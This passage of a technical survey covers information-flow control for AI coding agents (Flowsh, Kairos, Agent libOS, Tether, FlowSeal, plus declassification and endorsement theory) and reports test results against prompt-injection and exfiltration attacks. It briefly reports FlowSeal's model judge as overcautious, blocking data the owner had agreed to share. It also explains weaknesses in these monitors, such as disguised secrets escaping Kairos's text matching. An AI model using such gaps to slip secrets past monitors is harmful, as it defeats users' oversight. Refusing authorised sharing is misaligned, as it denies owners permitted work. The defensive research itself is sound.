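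Rules that depend on such history are common. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instructions that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. Of these projects, 81% had at least one rule that depended on the order of events or the origin of data. One example was a rule that data from the project's environment variable file must not reach the network. A harness that checks only tool calls can't enforce this rule, because a single script can both read the file and open a network connection.

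A monitor that watches the programs themselves can detect both steps, but it may detect the leak only after the data has left. Several recent systems therefore run the command but hold back its effects until they have checked them.

### Labels on processes and files

Asbestos (2005), HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007) attached labels to whole processes and files, and the operating system checked the flows between them. This is called decentralised information-flow control, because any process can create a label for its own data and decide who may remove it. Older systems left such decisions to a central security officer. In Flume, a process $p$ may send a message to a process $q$, when neither has special privileges, only if $S_p \subseteq S_q$, where $S_p$ and $S_q$ are their sets of secrecy tags. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues designed HiStar to minimise trusted code, and it fully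 trusts only the kernel, the core of the operating system (*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*). Asbestos automatically raises the label of a process that receives secret data. *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, by Krohn and Tromer, showed that these automatic changes can leak kilobits of data per second. A Flume process has to request a new label before it receives the data, and Krohn and Tromer proved noninterference for a formal model of Flume. Their proof does not cover Flume's actual code or leaks through shared hardware.

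Flume stops a program from reading a secret file while a public network connection is open, even if the program never uses the connection. Deciding this early is awkward for an agent. Flowsh, a shell for agents developed mostly at Microsoft (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026, *FLOWSH*), lets the program read the file and waits until data is about to leave before deciding whether to allow it.

### A deployment under Flowsh

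Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox. A monitor in the Linux kernel records which files the command opens, and a proxy handles all its network traffic. Flowsh gives the whole command $c$ one label:

$$\ell_{\text{sh}}(c) = \ell_{\text{ctx}} \;\sqcup\; \ell_{\text{arg}} \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{f \in F(c)} \ell(f) \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{e \in E(c)} \ell(e).$$

Here $\ell_{\text{ctx}}$ is the label of the agent's context, and $\ell_{\text{arg}}$ covers any hidden values the harness inserted into the command. $F(c)$ is the set of files the command opened, and $E(c)$ is the set of servers it connected to. Costa and colleagues' rule labels a command's output with every secret the command could have read. Flowsh uses only the files the command opened, so the output of a command that counts the lines of a public file can keep a public label.

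Flowsh clears the environment variables that a command would normally inherit. Suppose, then, that the developer keeps the hosting token in a file, which only the developer and the hosting company may read. The other project files are public. A deployment proceeds like this:

1. The harness passes Flowsh the command and the label of the context, which is public.
2. The script opens the token file. The command's label now allows only the developer and the hosting company as readers.
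3. The script sends the upload. The proxy holds the request while Flowsh checks the label, then forwards it because the hosting company is a permitted reader.
4. The script writes a build log and prints "deployed". When the command ends, Flowsh gives the log and the printed output the command's final label.
5. If the harness shows the output to the model, the context takes on that label too.

Flowsh stores each file's label in the file system, attached to the file's underlying record rather than its name. The label survives renaming, new sessions and restarts, and commands in the sandbox cannot change it. Flowsh keeps a separate label for the file names in each directory, since names can reveal information too.

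If a network request violates the policy, the proxy refuses to send it and the command continues. The agent can then request the user's approval and run a new command. The policy also covers requests that only fetch a page, because the URL can contain data. Flowsh holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes. It then applies them if the policy allows. Otherwise, the user accepts or rejects them all together.

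The deploy script can still print the token, but Flowsh labels the output before the model reads it, so the harness can store the output under a name and show the model only that name, as FIDES does. Kim and colleagues' test agent hid values this way and used a quarantined model to read them. The harness would also have to hide the exit code and the list of blocked connections, because both can depend on the token. Flowsh can instead make the token file unreadable to every command, but then the deploy script can't use the token.

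Kim and colleagues aim to guarantee that every action the labels and policy define as unsafe requires approval. As with FIDES, the guarantee doesn't cover a dishonest model provider. They also don't prove noninterference. Flowsh's labels rise automatically, as Asbestos's did. All programs within one command share a label, which avoids the particular problem that Krohn and Tromer found between Asbestos processes. But labels also change on files that later commands read, so Krohn and Tromer's result is a good reason not to assume noninterference across commands without a proof.

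### What the tests measured

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with four other setups, using GPT-6.2 Sol as the model. Three were sandboxes. The lax one allowed everything, the standard one restricted writing and limited network access to commonly used sites, and the strict one blocked all writing and allowed connections only to package repositories. The fourth setup kept a label for the agent's context but treated every command's output as untrusted and confidential.

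The tests used 17 office and software tasks, such as planning a week from messages and a calendar, and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. Each setup attempted every task three times. In one version of the test, an ideal approver rejected every action that an attack had influenced and approved everything else:

| Setup | Office and software tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
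|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Context labels only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. The researchers have not tested whether the information Flowsh provides helps real users make better decisions.

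The other version, in which nobody could approve anything, included 19 attack tasks built on the office and software tasks. The attack tasks were run under the worst-case assumption that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once planted text had reached it.

| Setup | Office and software tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
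| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Context labels only | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

On the office and software tasks, Flowsh failed only when a task combined confidential data with untrusted data. Without approvals, it completed 6 of the 27 runs of those tasks and all 24 of the other runs.

These results are weaker evidence about secrets than they look. The test policy allowed a network request if the destination was a permitted reader or if the command had been influenced only by trusted data. Suppose the developer has marked the hosting service's replies as trusted, and the deploy script prints the token. The agent could then quote the token in a public bug report, and the policy would allow the request. The policy prevents an attacker from making the agent send out a secret, but the agent can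 still leak one by mistake. Kim and colleagues point out that users can remove the exception for trusted data, but that the agent would then need more approvals and complete fewer tasks without them. They did not measure the size of these effects.

The Terminal-Bench results provide even less evidence about confidentiality, because the task files were labelled public and trusted. The large reduction in approvals on that benchmark mainly shows that Flowsh can recognise harmless commands. Only 8 of the 19 attack tasks were attempts to send out confidential data, and the rest were attempts to overwrite protected files.

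In a separate speed test, Flowsh took 412 to 982 milliseconds per command, compared with 61 to 78 for the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens. Flowsh also stops every program when the command that started it ends. This caused 21 of the 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs in the version with approvals, because those tasks needed a server or a virtual machine to keep running in the background.

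### Kairos at the edge of the machine

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that puts the entire agent in a small virtual machine and monitors what crosses the boundary, without looking inside the shell. Tool calls and scripts written by the agent look the same at that boundary because both appear as file operations and network requests. Kairos monitors the agent from outside, so it works with closed-source agents that nobody can modify.

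Hempel and colleagues guarantee confinement but not authorisation, which is the choice of which effects to release. Confinement means that every outside effect passes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. The guarantee holds even for a fully hostile agent, provided that the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly and the agent has no other way out.

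Kairos records the text that the agent reads from sources marked as sensitive. If part of that text later appears in a request to a destination that is not cleared to receive it, Kairos refers the request to a person or a second language model. While the request is under review, Kairos can hold some effects and let the agent continue working. An operator can also forbid an effect outright, and the second model cannot overrule that.

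Kairos ignores capitalization and spacing when it compares tokens, but like masking, it misses a token that has changed in other ways. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values; if it does, only confinement still works.

Kairos cannot keep the token out of the model's context. When a script in the virtual machine prints the token, the output stays inside the boundary until the agent sends it to the model provider. Kairos logs that traffic and lets it through, because Hempel and colleagues treat the provider as part of the agent. The log would at least show that the agent sent the token to the provider.

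On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-4.1 from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. Completion fell to 42.7% when Kairos refused every uncertain effect instead of referring it to the second model. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to them with an adapter. The results therefore support the decision procedure but don't test how well Kairos handles shell commands. Measured separately, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

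### Agent libOS and the model as a recipient

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to guaranteeing that secrets stay out of the model's context. It describes a runtime (software that manages an agent's memory, tools and permissions) in which data carries labels for sensitivity and trust. The runtime checks these labels before it delivers data to any outside recipient, including the language model. By default, a recipient that the operator hasn't listed may receive only data of normal sensitivity. If the agent reads the token through the runtime's own file tool and the token file has a higher sensitivity label, the runtime can refuse to put the token into a query to the model.

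The runtime can check what it passes to a shell command, but it doesn't track which files the command opens. If the deploy script reads the token file and prints the token, the runtime has no file label to attach to the output. The operator could label all shell output as secret, but that would bring back the problem Flowsh was built to solve. Zhang states that what a trusted shell does with data it receives is outside the threat model, and that Agent libOS does not establish noninterference.

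In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS carried out 119 effects, none of them unauthorized, compared with 20 unauthorized effects out of 29 for a simple wrapper around the same tools. The scripts fixed the agent's actions in advance, so this tests the runtime's checks, not a model's behavior. All 12 runs of longer tasks with a real model also passed their safety checks.

### Refusing the output

Sistla and colleagues' system, Tether, can apply a rule at the moment a secret would reach the model. Like Flowsh, it runs a command in a temporary layer and tracks which files its programs read. If a program prints anything after reading a file, Tether treats the agent as having read that file. A policy can forbid such reads for files labelled secret. Sistla and colleagues also provide a way to prove, in Lean, that no sequence of permitted actions gives the context a secret label.

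Such a proof covers the policy but not the step that turns system calls into reads, copies and uploads. Sistla and colleagues instead test that step with randomly generated sequences of file operations. Tether leaves the context's label unchanged when the policy denies a read, which is correct only if the harness withholds the output.

| System | Can it keep a labelled secret from the model? | What it restricts after the model has read the secret |
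|---|---|---|
| Flowsh | Yes, if the harness hides the labelled output | Network requests and file changes |
| Kairos | No | Effects that leave the virtual machine |
| Agent libOS | Yes for data the runtime has labelled, but it can't see what a command reads | Deliveries that pass through the runtime |
| Tether | Yes, if the policy forbids the read and the harness withholds the output | Network requests and file changes |

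Tether's rule would be hard to use for the deployment. If the deploy script reads the token itself, uploads the site and prints only "deployed", Tether counts this as a read of the token file, so a policy that forbids such reads rejects the command. By then the new website may already be public, because Tether checks and forwards network requests while the command is running.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded actions of coding agents, using one policy for all tasks. Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. The scope excludes attacks that use state Tether does not trace, such as a database. Tether can block all access to such a service but can't follow individual pieces of data through it.

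### One secret and everything written after it

The word "deployed" gets a secret label because these monitors detect that a program opened a file, but not what it did with the contents. *Laminar*, which combines labels in the operating system with labels inside programs, notes the same weakness in the older systems, which control access to files and connections but track data within a program inefficiently.

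Flowsh is the coarser of the two file-tracking monitors. It counts a file as read in full as soon as a program opens it, and it applies the file's label to every program in the command. The label even applies to files written before the secret was opened, because Flowsh checks for file changes only at the end of the command. If the deploy script builds the site and then reads the token, the finished pages on the developer's disk get the token's label, although the token cannot have influenced them. Tether keeps a separate list of sources for each program and passes it on only to programs downstream.

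With Flowsh, label creep also spreads from the conversation to the disk. When a command changes an existing file, the file's new label combines its old label with the command's, so restrictions accumulate over weeks of work. The developer can limit this buildup by having the agent build the site in one command and upload it in another, so that the build never touches the token.

Kim and colleagues accept that their labels can block harmless actions, but say that following data inside programs would require separate analysis for each programming language and slow the programs down. They suggest recording the order of file accesses more reliably, so that files written before a secret was read don't get the secret's label. They also suggest that Flowsh could manage network credentials itself. If it did this the way a credential proxy does, the deployment would not pick up the token's label.

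Sistla and colleagues defend the same kind of overestimate, arguing that a few false alarms are better than missed flows. Their low rates of wrongly stopped runs support this view for ordinary coding tasks. Zhang keeps labels even when the model seems not to have used the data, but lets a person approve one-time releases as exceptions.

Hempel and colleagues conclude the opposite, arguing that if Kairos passed every label on to every later effect, it would have to refer almost everything for a decision after the agent's first untrusted read. Matching text avoids this, but a disguised secret may lose its label. That makes text matching a poor choice for protecting a short random token if an attacker may control the agent, but a more reasonable one if the main danger is a script that prints the token unchanged.

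## Declassification and endorsement rules

A strict harness withholds even the word "deployed" from the model, because the script prints it only if the hosting service accepts the token. To be useful, the agent has to learn at least whether the upload worked, so the developer needs a rule that declassifies only this fact. Trust labels create a similar need, because an agent that finds the right folder name in a stranger's bug report can use it only if a rule endorses it.

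### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, sort release rules by what information they release, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. For the deployment, a developer might answer as follows:

| Question | Rule for the deployment |
|---|---|
| What? | "Worked" or "failed", and nothing else from the service's reply |
| Who? | The developer, with no influence from anything the agent reads |
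| Where? | Only in the function that handles the upload |
| When? | Only after an upload, and at most ten times per token |

A declassification rule can fail if it leaves even one question open. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop is allowed to log at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If the rule doesn't specify who picks the digits, different purchases can reveal different digits until the whole number has been exposed.

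A definition called delimited release makes the "what" precise. Let $v(k)$ be 1 if the hosting service accepts token $k$ and 0 if it does not, and let $r(a,k)$ again be the result that the harness returns for call $a$. The harness releases no more than the token's validity if

$$v(k_A) = v(k_B) \implies r(a, k_A) = r(a, k_B) \quad \text{for every permitted call } a.$$

This definition requires noninterference only between pairs of tokens that are both valid or both invalid, so a reply that includes the token's expiry date still violates it. It doesn't restrict where the release happens, so a stray debug line that printed "valid" would be allowed.

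The condition also fails for some releases that look harmless. Suppose the developer lets the agent see a hash of the token, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, so that it can check whether two stored copies match. If no two tokens have the same hash, the condition only compares a token with itself, so every program passes, including one that prints the token. Sabelfeld and Sands attribute this to the definition ignoring how hard a function is to invert. Answers with only a few possible values avoid the problem, since one such answer cannot identify a long random token.

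### How much an answer reveals

A login page that rejects a guess still reveals that the guessed password is wrong. An answer with $m$ possible values reveals at most $\log_2 m$ bits on average, so a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit.

It usually reveals far less. If someone tests a single guess against a random 128-bit key, the answer is "yes" with probability $p = 2^{-128}$, and the average information is

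$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{-37} \text{ bits}.$$

A "yes" would reveal the entire key, but the chance of getting one is about 1 in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. For weaker secrets, the average number of bits revealed can understate the risk. If a password is one of 1,000 equally likely choices, a guess reveals only about 0.011 bits on average but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

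The deploying agent makes no guesses, because the proxy always attaches the stored token, and asking again whether that token is valid reveals nothing new. But the developer may want the agent to learn more, such as which of three causes the log describes. The bounds for separate answers add up, as they do for a sequence of actions. Ten answers about three causes reveal at most $10 \log_2 3 \approx 15.8$ bits, which leaves at least 112 bits of a random 128-bit key unknown on average. A four-digit PIN holds only 13.3 bits, so the bound allows the same ten answers to reveal all of it. A rule should therefore limit the number of answers as well as their form, and the limit should depend on the secret.

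The typed answers in FIDES don't limit how much they reveal about a secret in total, although their labels record the type of each answer. When the harness combines two values, it joins their types, and the join of "yes or no" with "yes or no" is still "yes or no". Two answers about the same secret can therefore reveal two bits under a label that indicates only one. To enforce a limit, the harness needs a separate count of the bits revealed about each secret, and it has to keep that count across retries and sessions.

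### Keeping attackers out of the decision

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, addressed the question of who controls a release. Under robust declassification, an attacker who interferes with a system learns no more than one who only watches. The shortest example of a violation comes from Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*:

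$$p := u \times s$$

Here $s$ is secret, everyone can read $p$, and the untrusted variable $u$ starts at zero. Someone who can only read $p$ sees 0 and learns nothing, but someone who can also change $u$ to 1 learns the secret.

Kanniwadi and Myers express the property as a comparison between attackers. Write $[\![P \mid A]\!]$ for everything that program $P$ outputs and attacker $A$ learns when they run together. The program is robust if

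$$\forall A \in \text{Active} \;\; \exists B \in \text{Passive}: \quad [\![P \mid A]\!] \approx [\![P \mid B]\!],$$

where a passive attacker cannot change any data and $\approx$ means equivalent behavior. In the example, no passive attacker can reproduce what the active one learns, because $s$ never reaches anyone who leaves $u$ at zero.

An agent can break this rule during ordinary use. Suppose the upload function returns whichever field of the service's reply the model requests, and the model has just read a stranger's web page. Text on that page could then influence which field the function releases. The developer could prevent this by fixing the field in advance.

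Sabelfeld and Sands point out that robust declassification accepts any leak as intended unless an attacker can affect it. A deploy script that prints the token on every run is robust by this definition, so the developer also needs a rule limiting what the script can release.

Microsoft wrote a robust declassification policy for a tool that posts messages to Teams channels. The policy is in Rego, a language for access rules, and the harness evaluates it before each call:

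1. If only trusted data has influenced the conversation, the harness allows the call.
2. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and allows the call if all of them may read the message.
3. If some may not, it asks the user and lists the people who would newly learn the content.
4. It refuses the call if it cannot work out that list, for example because the lookup fails.

In a trusted conversation, the first branch sends the message without checking who is in the channel. Costa and colleagues justify this kind of rule by assuming that a release from a trusted context is intentional. That assumption fails when a script prints a token by accident, and Flowsh's similar exception for trusted data has the same problem. A developer who wants to protect tokens should therefore remove the first branch.

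### Endorsing what outsiders supply

Once an agent has read an untrusted page, a strict version of the robust rule stops it from releasing anything for the rest of the conversation. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) relaxes the rule by letting programs endorse untrusted data and then use it in decisions about releases. Endorsement gives attackers some influence over those decisions again, so it needs its own rules.

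*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes how a password checker can fail. The checker endorses a guess from an untrusted user, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the result. The flawed version labels the guess as secret, so a faulty program can pass the stored password itself as the guess without violating any flow rule. The checker then logs in someone who doesn't know the password. The mistake is to endorse the value as the user's choice when the user could not have known it.

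Their remedy, transparent endorsement, lets a program endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could also read it. An agent can have the same problem with a quarantined model. Suppose that model reads a stranger's bug report together with the secret deploy log and extracts a folder name. The harness shouldn't endorse the name as the stranger's suggestion, because the name may contain something from the log that the stranger never saw. This objection doesn't apply if the model reads only the bug report.

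Nonmalleable information flow combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification. Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate it with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer, who endorses both and then reveals them. Suppose each bid's label lets nobody read it unless Alice and Bob both agree. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but because both bids have the same label, the flow rules let him compute his bid as hers plus one and win at the lowest possible price.

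The trick fails if Alice's bid is given a less restrictive label, one that needs only her consent for release, because her bid can then no longer flow into a value labelled as Bob's. Kanniwadi and Myers remark that the higher confidentiality label made the program less secure. A developer who gives all data the most secret label possible "to be safe" can therefore weaken a system that also endorses data.

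These properties are harder to check than noninterference, which compares two runs of a program. Cecchetti and colleagues' definitions compare four runs because they have to vary both the secret and the attack. They also depend on records of each declassification and endorsement inside the program. Kanniwadi and Myers instead compare attackers. They define a program as nonmalleable if attackers who can alter data based on secrets they cannot read gain nothing from that ability.

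### Endorsement rules for agents

LLMbda's `endorse` operation changes a value's trust label but not its secrecy label. It has no effect in code that runs because of untrusted data, so an attacker who gets a model to write an `endorse` command gains nothing directly. But if one endorsement makes a stranger's text trusted and the agent then turns that text into code, the code runs as trusted and can make further endorsements.

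Garby and colleagues block such chains with what they call robust endorsement. A wrapper marks every value it endorses, and the interpreter stops the program if it tries to endorse a marked value. Model-generated code may use the wrapper but not the raw endorsement operation. They have not yet formally stated what this achieves, but it would barely restrict their banking agent, which endorses each value only once.

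A second wrapper accepts only values from a fixed list. In the paper's example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. Whoever wrote the email can influence only which category is chosen. With $n$ categories, an attacker controls at most $\log_2 n$ bits per endorsement. This doesn't work for account numbers or payment amounts, the values the banking agent most needs to endorse, because no short list can cover them.

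Neither wrapper would let the agent learn whether its upload worked, because that requires declassification. Garby and colleagues note that swapping the roles of trust and secrecy turns their operation into declassification. Their theorem would then protect trust labels but no longer limit what the program reveals about secrets.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) limits each endorsement to one purpose. The model may propose a value it found in untrusted text, but the proposal carries no authority. Trusted code must validate the value and issue a typed release, which is valid for a single field of a single kind of call. For example, a build log may supply the path of the file to edit, but that path cannot be used to choose the tool, approve the change or trigger a second run. Separate checks cover the call itself and the effect of anything the tool will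 interpret, such as a patch or a shell command. All of these permissions must refer to the same action.

In 400 test episodes with coding agents, the system completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no call that escaped the checks. The result depends on good validators, and the paper does not claim that they are complete. Santos-Grueiro calls the validating code a "declassifier", but the older term for what it does is "endorsement", because it decides which untrusted data may influence an action. It would stop a stranger's text from redirecting an upload, but it would not stop the deploy script's output from reaching the model.

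### Asking a person

Some releases are too unusual for a general rule. After a failed deployment, the developer may want to send the complete, confidential log to the hosting company's support team. In Zhang's Agent libOS, a person can approve this as an exact one-shot release. The system ties the approval to the agent process, the operation, the recipient, the exact content, the versions of the source files, their labels and a deadline. If the log changes before the message is sent, the approval no longer applies.

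The release works only once. The log keeps its label, so a later message needs a new approval. If the connection drops and the runtime cannot determine whether the message arrived, it treats the approval as used and does not retry. A person can waive the secrecy limit this way only if the recipient's rule permits such exceptions, and cannot waive a minimum trust requirement.

This answers all four of Sabelfeld and Sands's questions precisely, if the person reads the request. To measure how many requests people would face, Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed across all the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action required 48.2 approvals, averaged over five repetitions. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4 with the same share of tasks completed, and FIDES needed 18.8. With o4-mini, FIDES needed 36.8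 and Prudentia 19.2, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it asks users to endorse data rather than approve actions. If a trustworthy email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. That one decision matters more, because the user no longer reviews what the agent does with each item.

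Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out declassification, the equivalent of endorsement for secrets. They argue that whether an agent should share private information depends heavily on the situation, so users should approve each call instead of declassifying a whole document. This is sensible for a token, which the hosting company may see but a public forum may not. It also means that endorsement doesn't reduce approval requests for releasing secrets. GAAP still had to ask users about these releases, even with stored permissions.

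The Prudentia measurements involved no real users. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every request in a successful task. They excluded failed tasks, in which agents often repeated blocked actions, so the request counts omit some requests that a real user would have seen. The counts measure how often an agent interrupts the user, but they don't measure how well people decide once they are tired of being asked. Labels could improve the requests. Microsoft suggests that a dialog could highlight where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to what.

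### Letting a model judge

A language model can judge release requests without getting tired of them. FlowSeal, the defence presented in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, uses one for a personal assistant that holds private records. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message or shared document. It allows anything sent to recipients the owner trusts and blocks anything sent to those on a blacklist. For any other recipient, it sends the proposed text and the relevant private records to an isolated model, which returns "safe" or "blocked".

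The paper contrasts this with FIDES and wrongly says that the language model enforces FIDES's policies, when FIDES checks labels outside the model. FlowSeal does use a model as the judge, so its confidentiality theorem guarantees that nothing derived from a private record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the judge makes a mistake.

In tests, the judge made few mistakes. When outsiders disguised requests for private data as ordinary shared work, a defence based on prompts leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items and FlowSeal 0.5%. Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3%. The following results, from the same disguised requests and a separate set of harmless tasks, show how much depends on the judge:

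| Version of FlowSeal | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Judge replaced by a rule that always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Judge replaced by a rule that always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interception of outgoing calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

Without the judge, the system either was useless or leaked data. The always-blocking version should not leak more than the complete one, so differences of about one percentage point probably come from chance or from the language model that scored the leaks. But the judge was overcautious. When the owner had agreed to share the data, the agent disclosed 32.7% of it with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the four other defences in that test.

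A leak rate of 0.5% would be good for a filter, but it is not a guarantee, and the tests behind it excluded prompt injection. The judge never sees the conversation, but it reads the outgoing text, which an outsider may have influenced. Untrusted data can therefore still affect the decision to release, which robust declassification forbids. The design also suits tokens badly because the judge, like a quarantined model, has to read the token itself.

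### Fixed code

For the deployment, the developer can avoid both the approval request and the judge with a few lines of trusted code outside the sandbox:

```python
def report_upload(token_name, reply):
    if answers_given[token_name] >= 10:
        return "limit reached"
    answers_given[token_name] += 1
    return "worked" if reply.status == 200 else "failed"
```

The model receives one of three fixed phrases, whatever else the service's reply contains. Code like this always gives the same answer for the same reply and count, doesn't rely on anyone paying attention, and doesn't require a model to read the token. A person and a model judge each lack at least one of these properties.

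The function's author could mistakenly return the text of the reply instead of its status, but a reviewer can find that mistake by reading one line. Kanniwadi and Myers give this kind of review a formal basis. For programs in a small language that pass its type checker, they used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that a powerful attacker can achieve nothing more than a much weaker one could achieve at the explicit declassifications and endorsements. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those points. The proof doesn't extend to a harness written in an ordinary language, where data may also escape at other points.

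Fixed code handles only the cases its author foresaw. This function returns "failed" for both a network fault and an expired token. Returning a different phrase for each known cause would help the agent, but it would also raise the limit on how much each answer can reveal. A person would still have to handle unfamiliar errors.

In Zhang's runtime, a person decides whether to allow such exceptions. A classifier model, off by default, can stop an automatic approval or refer a request to a person. It cannot grant a permission that the fixed checks have withheld, so a classifier error alone cannot release a secret.
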